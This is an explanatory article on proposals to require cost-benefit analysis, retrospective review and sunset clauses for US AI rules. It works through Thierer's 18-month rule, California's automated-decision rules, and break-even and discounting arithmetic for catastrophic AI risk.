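# Mandatory cost-benefit analysis and sunset clauses for AI regulations

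## What is proposed, and who proposes it

Several market-oriented policy analysts in the United States want every rule on artificial intelligence to undergo a formal cost-benefit analysis before lawmakers adopt it, to face a review once it is in force, and to carry a sunset clause, which makes it expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. American governments have used cost-benefit analysis and sunset clauses for decades, but the analysts want both applied to all AI rules. The debate has resumed in late 2026. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote that members of the incoming Congress want heavy-handed AI regulation, and urged a lighter kind that could survive a presidential veto.

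Cost-benefit analysis compares all of a rule's expected benefits and costs, in money where possible, against what would happen without the rule. A retrospective review examines whether a rule already in effect has done what its makers intended, and at what cost. A sunset clause ends a law or rule on a set date unless lawmakers or regulators renew it. Some versions of the proposal add a sunrise clause, which delays a law until stated conditions hold, such as an agency having the staff to enforce it.

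Proponents contrast these tools with the precautionary principle, the view that lack of full proof of a serious harm is no reason to delay measures against it. They usually describe the principle in stronger terms. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell, 2017) describes it as limiting or banning applications out of fear of the worst case. The first description is much milder, since a government could accept it and only require companies to report their safety tests.

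The proposals cover both statutes, which legislatures pass, and regulations, which agencies issue under authority that a statute gives them. Presidential orders already require executive agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their major regulations, but those orders do not bind Congress or the states. Much of the proposers' concern is with state and city laws. *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, which the International Center for Law & Economics filed with the White House science office in October 2025, singled out Colorado, California and New York City. The distinction between statutes and regulations also matters for sunset clauses, because an agency could renew a regulation through its own procedures, while renewing a federal statute takes both chambers of Congress and, normally, the president's signature.

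### Thierer's 18-month rule

Adam Thierer set out the most exact version in 2012, in a Forbes column in May and again in July on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog. He was then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. Thierer wrote that every new technology proposal should include a provision ending the law or regulation 18 months after enactment. He also wanted policymakers to reopen all existing technology laws and regulations and repeal within 18 months any they could not substantiate a compelling reason to keep. They could reinstate the rest, but each reinstated rule would also expire after 18 months.

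Thierer wanted the bar for keeping a rule to be "fairly high". Each time policymakers adopted or renewed a rule, they would have to carry out a "robust cost-benefit analysis" and clearly demonstrate "tangible harm or actual market failure". (A market failure occurs when buyers and sellers, left alone, produce a worse result than they could, for instance because a company does not pay for the damage it causes.) "Conjectural harms and boogeyman scenarios" would not count. A regulator could meet this standard by adding up losses from AI-assisted fraud, but probably not by giving good reasons to expect a harm that has not yet happened. The words "or actual market failure" do leave some room to argue otherwise.

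The figure of 18 months comes from Moore's Law, the rule of thumb, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, that computers' processing power doubles roughly every 18 months while prices stay about the same. Thierer reasoned that if information markets move at that speed, policy should too. This analogy is the only basis for the number, and the pace of chip improvement is a poor guide to how fast a rule on, say, consumer fraud goes out of date. A Mercatus colleague who retold the plan some years later in Reason's *What Government Can Learn From Moore's Law* gave the lifespan as 18 months to two years.

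The analogy rests on what scholars call the pacing problem: technology changes faster than governments can change the law. Thierer (2023), in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, observed that almost every discussion of technology governance now alludes to it. The problem is real, and it is a reason for expiry dates, because a rule written today will soon fit badly. But the same slowness makes short deadlines very hard for governments to meet. The International Center for Law & Economics recounts that the federal road-safety agency spent 15 months on a General Motors petition about a self-driving car before asking for public comment.

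Colorado's governor signed the state's AI law in May 2024, and by the fall of 2025 legislators had delayed its effective date to June 30, 2026. A strict 18-month sunset rule would have ended the law in November 2025, seven months before it was due to take effect, so nobody could have reviewed its results. Thierer conceded a similar problem on the Technology Liberation Front, writing that his plan leaves little room for antitrust law, which almost never moves that fast. He asked what option remained but to largely abandon the effort.

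### How the emphasis moved to preemption

Thierer paired sunsets with a moratorium on new rules from early on. In *Issa's Plan to Hold Back the Flood of Internet Regulation* (2012), he proposed the 18-month sunset as an alternative, or perhaps an addition, to Congressman Darrell Issa's plan for a two-year moratorium on internet legislation. Over the next decade, the moratorium became a larger part of Thierer's program than the sunset.

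In their 2017 Mercatus paper, Thierer and colleagues applied his philosophy of "permissionless innovation" to AI, under which people may try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. By 2023 Thierer had moved to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government. In his work there, he prefers existing law and "soft law", meaning voluntary standards, codes of practice and negotiation among interested parties, but he allowed that some additional advance restrictions on algorithms may eventually become more necessary.

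In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), Thierer asked Congress either to override state AI laws with federal law or to bar certain new AI rules at every level of government for a limited time. The second option puts the time limit on the ban instead of on the rules, as older sunset proposals did, so there are no new rules of the barred kind to review while the ban lasts. Thierer cited as a precedent the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which kept federal regulators from setting safety rules for people who fly on private spacecraft. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because those passengers had to give informed consent in writing, which people harmed by an AI system may never have done, and because regulators kept their power to protect the general public.

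Thierer (2025) put preemption first in testimony that September to a House subcommittee, which Issa now chaired. He asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to leave their safety to federal standards bodies. He gave cost-benefit analysis one sentence near the end, saying that agencies' existing and new policies should face a "strict" version of it to minimize burdens on innovation. He proposed no sunset for AI rules, and he left room for new federal transparency requirements or tailored liability rules.

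Filings by Thierer's colleagues at the R Street Institute show much the same order of priorities. In March 2025 the institute endorsed 2020 White House guidance directing agencies to compare AI's benefits and costs with those of the systems it would replace. When the White House later asked which regulations hold AI back, the institute named energy, self-driving vehicles, cybersecurity and copyright as its four priorities, but not sunsets or a general cost-benefit test. In January 2026 Thierer signed a coalition letter for federal preemption that Americans for Prosperity (2026) published. He also told Pluribus News, for *Rising concerns over AI chatbots prompt legislative action*, that the year would bring a "crazy-quilt" of state chatbot rules. On this evidence, other people now do more than Thierer to advance the 18-month rule, which comes from his earlier work.

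Preemption divides people who agree on much else. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would preempt so many state laws.

### The versions written for AI

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that applies economics to legal questions, wants the White House budget office to revise Circular A-4, the guidance that agencies follow when they analyze regulations. The revision would require any analysis of an AI rule to include an "innovation-impact assessment", which would estimate how the rule affects the entry of new firms, competition over time and the country's position against foreign rivals. The recommendation does not include a similar assessment for harms that are hard to count, so it would probably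 add more to a rule's estimated costs than to its estimated benefits.

In its summary, the center asks for both sunset provisions and mandatory periodic review, but in its detailed recommendation to Congress it asks for only one or the other. The choice matters because a rule that gets a bad review stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas a sunset clause ends even a well-reviewed rule unless somebody acts to renew it.

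In *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (2025), the legal scholars Gregory Dickinson and Kevin Frazier would prefer to have no AI statute in most cases and to rely on the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. They argue that courts can already apply negligence, product liability and defamation law to AI, and that each case brings out facts about what went wrong. As a fallback, if legislators insist on a statute, it should contain a sunset clause, which "flips the burden of proof", along with a sunrise clause and a duty of review. The sunrise clause would delay enforcement until the agency is ready. For example, an agency that cannot evaluate a developer's technical disclosures should not yet enforce a duty to make them. The statute itself should name the reviewers, the measures they will use and the findings that would trigger repeal. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislatures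 will do any of this, since voters reward visible action over patient revision.

In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, economist James Broughel proposes a framework that emphasizes evidence before adoption. Policymakers would demonstrate that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them. The problem must be severe or systemic, and a few chosen examples would not be enough to prove it. The burden of proof would fall on whoever wants to regulate in advance. Broughel drew these steps from orders and guidance that federal agencies already follow, and would extend them to Congress and international bodies. Cost-benefit analysis is only one of three ranking methods he accepts, and he thinks it can mislead where the danger is human extinction. He mentions sunsets only briefly, for licensing schemes, which in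 his view should be hard to renew without strong evidence of success.

| Proposal | Tools | Interval | What officials would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thierer on the Technology Liberation Front, 2012 | Cost-benefit analysis; sunset; reassessment of all existing technology rules | 18 months | Tangible harm or actual market failure, at adoption and at every renewal |
| Thierer, 2025 testimony | Preemption of state laws; cost-benefit analysis of federal policies | None given | That the policy keeps burdens on innovation to a minimum |
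| International Center for Law & Economics, 2025 | Cost-benefit analysis with innovation-impact assessment; sunset or periodic review | None given | That benefits still exceed costs as the technology changes |
| Dickinson and Frazier, 2025 | Common law first; otherwise sunset, sunrise and review | None given | That the rule actually reduces the risk it targets |
| Broughel for the Competitive Enterprise Institute | Four-step evidence test; sunset for licensing | None given | A severe or systemic problem, and evidence that the remedy works |

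None of the versions written for AI specifies a sunset interval, although a two-year sunset and a ten-year sunset would be very different laws.

### Shared premises and the main objection

These writers know one another's work, so their agreement does not amount to several independent findings. Frazier and Thierer (2025) co-wrote *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, which explains a bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws. The International Center for Law & Economics and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law-journal article against legislating early, both cite Thierer on the dangers of early regulation.

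The proponents all hold that early rules are often wrong. Dickinson and Frazier give the best example. Bills in California and New York used the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its danger, to cover only the largest models, but more and more models exceed any fixed threshold as the technology improves. This is a fair criticism of fixed thresholds, but it doesn't show how often early rules fail, because Dickinson and Frazier don't count the ones that turned out well.

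Another shared premise is that bad rules persist, because companies reorganize around a law and some come to profit from it. A Lawfare essay on state AI bills describes laws as "hard to kill." Colorado is a partial counterexample. Its legislators postponed their AI law before it took effect, though postponement falls well short of repeal.

The proposers also argue that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, which must pay for legal review and paperwork out of smaller revenues. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. That is a heavy burden, but at about a fifth of the total, it is disproportionate only if small firms do less than a fifth of the business. The claim is weakest for frontier-model laws, whose thresholds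 are meant largely to exempt small developers.

People who want more AI regulation worry that the package can only hold regulation back, because a new rule must pass the test to take effect and again to stay in force, while a decision not to regulate faces no test and never expires. Supporters have sometimes described this as the attraction. Thierer's colleague at Reason observed that spending falls only when Congress fails to act before a deadline, and wrote that under expiry dates Washington's inertia would "play to the favor of limited government advocates". Critics see the same purpose in the campaign against state laws. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, described the failed ten-year moratorium as an attempt to beat back efforts to address AI's harms.

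Thierer answered in 2012 that policymakers can always reenact a rule they still think sensible. Mandatory review without automatic expiry would meet more of the objection, because the rule would stay in force if policymakers did nothing. Putting the expiry date on a limit on regulation, instead of on the regulation itself, would also meet more of it. A draft federal law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* takes this approach. Its bar on several kinds of state AI law ends after three years, while its federal requirements for developers stay in force.

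Restraints of that kind can outlast their expiry dates, however. Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which bars certain internet taxes, as a temporary measure in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, the limit on spaceflight safety rules was due to end in 2023, but Thierer now gives the date as 2028. Congress can therefore renew expiring provisions, but in both cases an industry stood to gain from the renewal, and an AI safety rule may have no such backer.

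## How a cost-benefit test for an AI rule works

Federal agencies already follow a procedure for their largest regulations under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. Its requirements are strictest for rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, a threshold that the Biden administration raised to $200 million in 2023.

### From a problem to a number

Suppose an agency wants developers of voice-cloning tools to build in safeguards against fraud. It must first show a problem that the market will not fix by itself. Here the losses fall on the victims rather than the developers, who therefore have too little reason to spend on safeguards. The agency then sets a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. If half the developers would add safeguards anyway, the agency should leave that half out of both the costs and the benefits. It also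 estimates the effects of alternatives, such as doing nothing, requiring only a warning label, or banning the riskiest tools.

Analysts next put money values on the effects. They multiply hours of compliance work by wages, and they count prevented fraud in dollars. For deaths they use the value of a statistical life, the amount a government assigns to preventing one expected death, which federal agencies have recently put above $10 million. Any benefits of AI that the rule delays or prevents count as costs of the rule, and any reduction in AI's risks counts as a benefit. For example, if the safeguards make voice cloning worse for patients who have lost their speech, that loss is a cost of the rule.

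Effects in different years then have to become one figure, the net present value (NPV):

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 0, 1, 2, …, T

Here t is the number of years from now, T is the last year in the analysis, and Bₜ and Cₜ are the rule's benefits and costs in year t. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which later dollars count for less than earlier ones, and Σ means adding up the results for all the years. A positive NPV means that the benefits exceed the costs, and the agency would normally choose the alternative with the highest NPV. The 1993 order is slightly less strict than the formula, because under it benefits must "justify" costs and agencies can consider effects that nobody can quantify.

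If the safeguards cost $300 million at the start and prevent $40 million of fraud a year for the next ten years, the rule's NPV is about $41 million at a discount rate of 3 percent, so it passes the test, but about minus $19 million at 7 percent, so it fails.

Those two rates come from the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the budget office guidance that the International Center for Law & Economics wants to amend for AI. The 2003 version is in force again. The Biden administration replaced it in November 2023. The new version dropped the 7 percent rate and, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, lowered the default from 3 percent to 2 percent, with still lower rates for the distant future. In Executive Order 14192, President Trump then directed the budget office to restore the 2003 version, which it did in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. EDGI's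 *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that experts object that federal law requires peer review of such guidance, and that nobody had called for one nearly ten months later.

The change matters most for rules whose benefits come late. Preventing $1 billion of harm 30 years from now is worth about $552 million today at a 2 percent discount rate, $412 million at 3 percent and $131 million at 7 percent.

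A separate budget office memo from November 2020, M-21-06, covers rules on private companies' use of AI. The memo, which is the 2020 guidance the R Street Institute endorsed, also tells agencies to weigh a rule's effect on innovation. It still appears to be in effect. The AI guidance that the budget office replaced in April 2025 covered agencies' own use of AI.

### The White House, the courts and the evidence of influence

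The agency sends its draft rule and the cost-benefit analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major rules. OIRA's staff gather objections from other parts of the government and negotiate changes with the agency. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes public comments, revises it and sends the final version back to OIRA for another review.

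OIRA seldom stops a rule outright. Dudley (2022) found that agencies withdrew about 6 percent of rules during review and that OIRA formally returned fewer than 1 percent. Even the 6 percent overstates the analysis's effect, since agencies also withdraw rules for political reasons. But these figures exclude rules that OIRA weakened and rules that an agency never sent because it expected trouble.

Opponents challenge most major rules in court, and agencies lose on about 30 percent of the challenged rules. By one measure the first Trump administration lost about 90 percent of the time. Most of these cases turn on procedure or on the limits of the agency's authority. When judges examine the economics, they ask whether the agency's choices were "arbitrary and capricious", and an agency can usually satisfy them by giving a reason for each choice. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington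 upheld a data-collection rule meant to help prevent financial crises, although the agency had described the benefits only in words. Two years earlier the same court had struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholder votes because it found the economic analysis inadequate. Judges may be growing stricter. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that made courts defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, though how courts review an agency's analysis is formally a separate question.

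Research suggests that cost-benefit analysis usually has little effect on regulatory decisions. Hahn and Tetlock (2008) reviewed the evidence and concluded that economic analysis had not had much impact. Ellig and colleagues (2012) wrote that it rarely if ever dictates a decision and more often has small effects on parts of one. Cecot and Hahn (2020) described analyses that agencies finished only after settling the rule, too late for the analysis to do much more than defend it.

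The effect also depends on how specific the rule is. When a regulation sets a technical limit, analysts can compare several limits and OIRA can push for the one with the highest estimated net benefits. When a regulation has a broad aim, a few pages of qualitative discussion give OIRA little basis for seeking changes. An AI rule that fixed an error rate for a medical device would be much more open to OIRA pressure than one that told developers to manage serious risks.

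### What "mandatory" would change

A new cost-benefit mandate would change little in the formal requirements for large federal regulations, but its legal force could make a big difference. Executive Order 12866 gives nobody a right to sue over a bad analysis. If a statute made a regulation's validity depend on a positive result, companies could challenge the calculations in court.

The bigger change would be for legislatures, which the presidential orders do not bind. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost the Treasury, but Congress does not have to estimate a law's benefits to society, and neither do most state legislatures. California requires an economic assessment of agency rules with an impact above $50 million, but not of bills with the same content. State agencies submit hundreds of regulations a year, and usually fewer than a dozen are "major," meaning they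 exceed that threshold, according to a California Legislature analysis.

National-security measures can also bypass the test, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026. On June 2 the White House had set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that tells one company it needs an export license. The letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the letter in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch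 Has No Rules* (2026). Lawfare observed that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The models became available again on July 1.

Executive Order 12866 did not require the Commerce Department to weigh costs and benefits before sending the letter, because the order covers agency statements of general applicability and the letter was addressed to one company. Yet the letter cut off customers around the world for almost three weeks, a larger effect than most AI regulations have had on a developer.

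A mandate that covered only "rules" would leave this gap open and give officials who wanted to avoid the test a reason to use letters more often. But a public analysis of each letter would take months, and the government may need to act within days on secret evidence. A short written estimate, due after the letter goes out, might be a reasonable compromise, though none of the proposals includes one.

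### The California rules on automated decisions

The fullest example of the test on an AI rule comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency. In 2024 it proposed rules on automated decision-making technology that would let consumers learn about and opt out of a company's use of software to make decisions about them. The package also called for risk assessments and yearly cybersecurity audits. It was well over the $50 million threshold, so the agency needed a full assessment, which the state's finance department had to review. Economists from a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento, prepared the assessment (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*).

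The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) put the first-year cost at $3.5 billion for 52,326 businesses, including about $2 billion for cybersecurity audits and $835 million for the automated-decision rules. The agency expected benefits of $1.5 billion in the first year and an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years, all from reduced cybercrime. It wrote that it could not find information to reliably quantify consumers' gains, such as less discrimination, and described them in words.

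The California Department of Finance (2024) broadly accepted the method but questioned several results. For instance, it asked why investment across the state would rise by nearly 36 percent by 2036.

Genest and Williams (2024), consultants for the California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a more damaging criticism in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*. They argued that the economists had miscalculated the growth of cybercrime. The economists took the total percentage rise in losses since 2016, divided it by the number of years, and compounded the result into the future. This gave 66 percent annual growth for corporate data breaches, when the correct compound rate was 30 percent. Over the 13 years to 2036, growth at 66 percent multiplies losses by more than 700, while growth at 30 percent multiplies them by about 30. Correcting the rates cut businesses' projected losses in 2036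 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

The mathematical point is sound, but it is not enough by itself to make the rules fail the test. The agency had multiplied the losses by five to allow for unreported crime and assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of them, which gives benefits of about $66 billion in 2036. With the corrected losses, the same steps give about $5.8 billion, still several times the yearly cost. The benefits come close to the cost only without the multiplication by five, which leaves about $1.2 billion. Genest and Williams rejected that multiplier because it came from a study of ransomware alone, and they found no good support for the 12.6 percent either.

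They also thought the cost estimate was too low. It left out companies based in other states, employee benefits such as health insurance, and the ongoing cost of handling consumers who opt out.

In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules after heavy criticism from businesses, the governor and legislators. The automated-decision rules would apply only where software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about things like loans, housing, jobs and health care. The agency also dropped behavioral advertising from the rules and phased in the cybersecurity audits. Its staff estimated that the first-year cost would fall to about $1.2 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025). The state approved the rules in September 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026.

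| | First estimate, August 2024 | After the narrowing, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost | $3.5 billion | About $1.2 billion |
| Ten-year cost | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Cost of the automated-decision rules | $835 million in the first year | $448 million over ten years |
| Ten-year benefits | $186 billion | $282 billion |
| Money value of the automated-decision rules' benefits | None given | None given |

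The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that some of the saving came from a new assumption rather than from narrower rules. The agency reasoned that because existing law already requires businesses to have reasonable security, all of them should already be using a recognized security framework, so it lowered its estimate of audit hours for every business. Analysts often assume full compliance with existing law, but this leaves out real costs when companies have not complied. The agency also estimated that the automated-decision rules would apply to only 10 percent of the businesses, a figure it attributed to its "knowledge and expertise".

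The estimated benefits rose even though the rules became weaker and started later. Most of the increase seems to come from moving the ten-year window from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts benefits at $111 billion for 2037, 67 percent more than the first estimate for 2036. That increase is very close to the growth rate that Genest and Williams had disputed, so the agency probably kept that rate.

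The cost figures probably helped change the decision, since the board asked for new ones and saw them alongside the narrower draft. But the first assessment put benefits at about 19 times costs, which, taken at face value, would have given the board little reason to narrow the rules. In 2024 the agency had also rejected milder alternatives as less effective. Opponents used only the cost estimates, and the agency had no published benefit figure for the automated-decision rules to cite in response.

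### Missing benefits, interested parties and cost caps

Those rules also illustrate the most common objection to the test, that costs are easier to count than benefits. The agency recorded hundreds of millions of dollars in costs for the automated-decision rules and no monetary benefits, so the rules would have failed if lawmakers had required a positive NPV for them alone. They passed as part of a package with cybersecurity audits.

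Defenders of the test can reply that federal guidance lets agencies describe benefits in words, and that a break-even analysis can show how large an unquantified benefit would need to be to justify a rule's costs. This reply works if the law requires only that benefits justify costs, but it does not help much if the law requires a positive figure for net benefits.

Some costs are hard to count too. Genest and Williams complained that the assessment ignored lost innovation. They calculated that AI could add $400 billion a year to California's economy by 2036, and that slowing even a small part of that growth would therefore cost tens of billions. Lost innovation does belong in the analysis, but their figure is based on a bank's forecast for generative AI as a whole, and they did not show how much a notice and an opt-out would reduce that growth.

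Estimates can also be biased because the people with the best information have a stake in the result. Companies know their own compliance costs and gain from high estimates, while an agency that wants its rule has reason to find large benefits. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, a campaign page, said the agency's own study predicted $14 billion in business costs over ten years. The agency's final documents put the original figure at $9.7 billion. After the agency halved that estimate, CalChamber (2025) still called its economic analysis "paper-thin".

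Still, interested parties can improve an analysis. The finance department noticed implausible results, but the Chamber's consultants used the published calculations to trace the cybercrime projections to the wrong kind of average. Publication did not make the agency accept the correction, however. A better procedure would have required the agency to respond to it before adopting the rules.

Some deregulatory orders limit the costs of rules without weighing their benefits. Executive Order 14192, the January 2025 order that restored the old Circular A-4, also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It required the total added cost of new regulations that fiscal year, after savings from repeals, to be well below zero. That total excludes benefits, so an agency issuing a fraud rule that cost $300 million and saved $1 billion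 would still have to find offsetting cuts elsewhere, even though the rule would pass a cost-benefit test. Supporters see such caps as a budget that makes agencies set priorities. That may be a fair aim, but a cap on costs can block a rule that would leave the public better off, which cost-benefit analysis is meant to prevent.

### Compliance costs that fall as AI improves

Cost estimates for AI rules may also go out of date unusually fast, because AI can do some of the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future systems to test models, compile transparency reports, watch for safety incidents and notify regulators. They agree on this even though they place themselves on generally opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI.

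O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates of $55 billion for initial compliance with California's 2018 privacy law and $61 billion for compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States and Canada. They also cite a study that found an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulatory tasks.

Automation would lower the costs estimated in California's assessment, which were calculated largely as hours of work multiplied by wages. If software halved the hours for a cybersecurity audit, much of the largest item would disappear. But a company that offers consumers a human appeal against an automated decision must still pay a person who understands the system and has authority to overrule it. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some costs will resist automation. They expect these to be larger than does the law professor Paul Ohm, who has argued that compliance costs will fall close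 to zero.

One proposal is to use "automatability triggers", under which a rule would take effect only once AI could bring the cost of compliance below a set level. This is a sunrise clause that depends on the regulated companies' costs instead of the agency's readiness. It would protect small developers from an expensive rule that arrives too early. But compliance costs don't necessarily fall before a model becomes dangerous, so the harm could occur before the rule takes effect. Somebody would also have to certify that the cost had fallen far enough, using information held mostly by companies that gain from delay.

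## Whether the test can handle catastrophic risk

California's economists could start from recorded losses to cybercrime, but analysts have no such record for catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or worse. Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, the loss would be enormous, and people may not get a second chance if their first precautions fail. Despite the lack of evidence, a rule against such a risk can very easily pass a cost-benefit test on paper.

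### A break-even example

For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, the formula for a break-even analysis is:

Δp = C / (N × V)

Here C is the rule's yearly cost, N is the number of lives at stake and V is the value of a statistical life. Δp is the smallest cut in the yearly chance of catastrophe that would repay the cost.

The US Department of Transportation currently sets the value of a statistical life, V, at $14.2 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives $14.1 million for the health department. At $14.2 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $4.8 quadrillion. A rule that costs $2 billion a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance that they all die by about 1 in 2.4 million. A rule that costs $155 billion a year, about half a percent of US output, would have to cut that chance by about 1 in 31,000.

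Officials derive V from what people will pay for small reductions in risk, and the reduction here is small, so the calculation may make sense even though $4.8 quadrillion is more than 150 times the country's yearly output. The cheaper rule costs about $6 per American, so the question is whether people would pay $6 a year to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 2.4 million. The more expensive rule costs about $456 per American.

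The result depends heavily on the size of the catastrophe:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut in yearly risk needed, $2 billion rule | Cut in yearly risk needed, $155 billion rule |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 31,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 92 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 71 | None is enough, because the lives are worth $142 billion |

These figures are for a rule that prevents deaths in the same year it costs money. If this year's spending prevents deaths 30 years from now, a 7 percent discount rate raises the cut in risk that the $2 billion rule needs, in the worst case, to about 1 in 320,000.

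A rule's benefit depends on how much it reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. Suppose the yearly chance of everyone dying is 1 in 1,000, and a rule removes one percent of that risk. The reduction is worth about $48 billion a year, which is 24 times the cost of the cheaper rule but less than a third of the cost of the more expensive one. If the rule instead moved development to less careful developers and raised the risk by the same amount, it would add $48 billion a year in expected losses to the cost of compliance. Nobody can measure a change that small in either direction. An opponent of the rule could just as easily claim that repealing it would cut the risk by 1 in 2.4 million, and the arithmetic would not show who was right.

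### When extreme outcomes dominate

Economists argued about this problem over climate change before they turned to AI. Analysts calculate an expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. They can usually ignore the most extreme outcomes because the probabilities are so small. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this shortcut can fail badly for catastrophes.

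Weitzman reasons that analysts can learn a good deal from past observations about common outcomes, but almost nothing about outcomes that have never occurred. Once they allow for this ignorance, the distribution of outcomes has a "fat tail", meaning that probabilities shrink only slowly as outcomes get worse. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected harm has no finite limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, an analyst has to put a value on the survival of civilization, and the answer depends largely on that value. In one of his examples, which sets this value very high, society would give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe.

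Weitzman described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle", although he derived it from the theory that underlies cost-benefit analysis. He put the burden of proof on analysts who leave out the extremes, which is roughly the opposite of Thierer's position. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among the few other dangers that might be comparable to climate change. He thought them less pressing, but admitted that this judgment was perhaps little more than raw intuition.

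Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even one in 100 quintillion, but real societies tolerate some tiny risks. The tail must also be fat enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, extreme outcomes dominate the analysis only if α > 1 + k, where α measures aversion to risk and k measures how quickly the tail thins out. He studied collapses in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and used a k of about 3 as an illustration. The theorem would then require an α of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

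That evidence is more reassuring about recessions and wars than about AI, because a record of countries that survived cannot include an extinction. Nordhaus's other reply applies better to AI. He pointed out that the theorem does not include policies, and that if no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, those strikes should not affect the choice of policy, however terrible they are.

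### Estimates of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied the value of life to AI risk. His baseline is a one-time 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years. He assumed that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's national output would remove a quarter of it. He valued a life at $10 million and gave no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national output each year for a decade on reducing the risk.

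Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of output, but in 33.1 percent of the runs it was zero. Spending is not worthwhile when:

ξ × T × W < 1

In this approximation, ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's output would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the expected value of the lives lost to the removable risk, measured in years of output. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worth it. If the spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. Nobody has good data on ξ, and Jones let it vary from 0 to 0.99, almost the full range of possible values.

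Growiec and Prettner found in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid catastrophic risk from AI, even if the risk is at the bottom of the range that AI experts give. But their comparison assumes that the payment would eliminate the risk, which no regulator can offer.

Cost-benefit analysis can also favor developing AI faster. In earlier work, Jones found that relatively large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, because delay would then lead to deaths too.

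Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, stay closest to what an American agency would do. They priced a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters at less than $400 billion, and assumed it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent for ten years leaves $646 billion, so the package passes. They consider a cut of 0.5 points a better estimate. With that cut and more typical values for lives and discounting, the benefits are over 20 times the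 costs.

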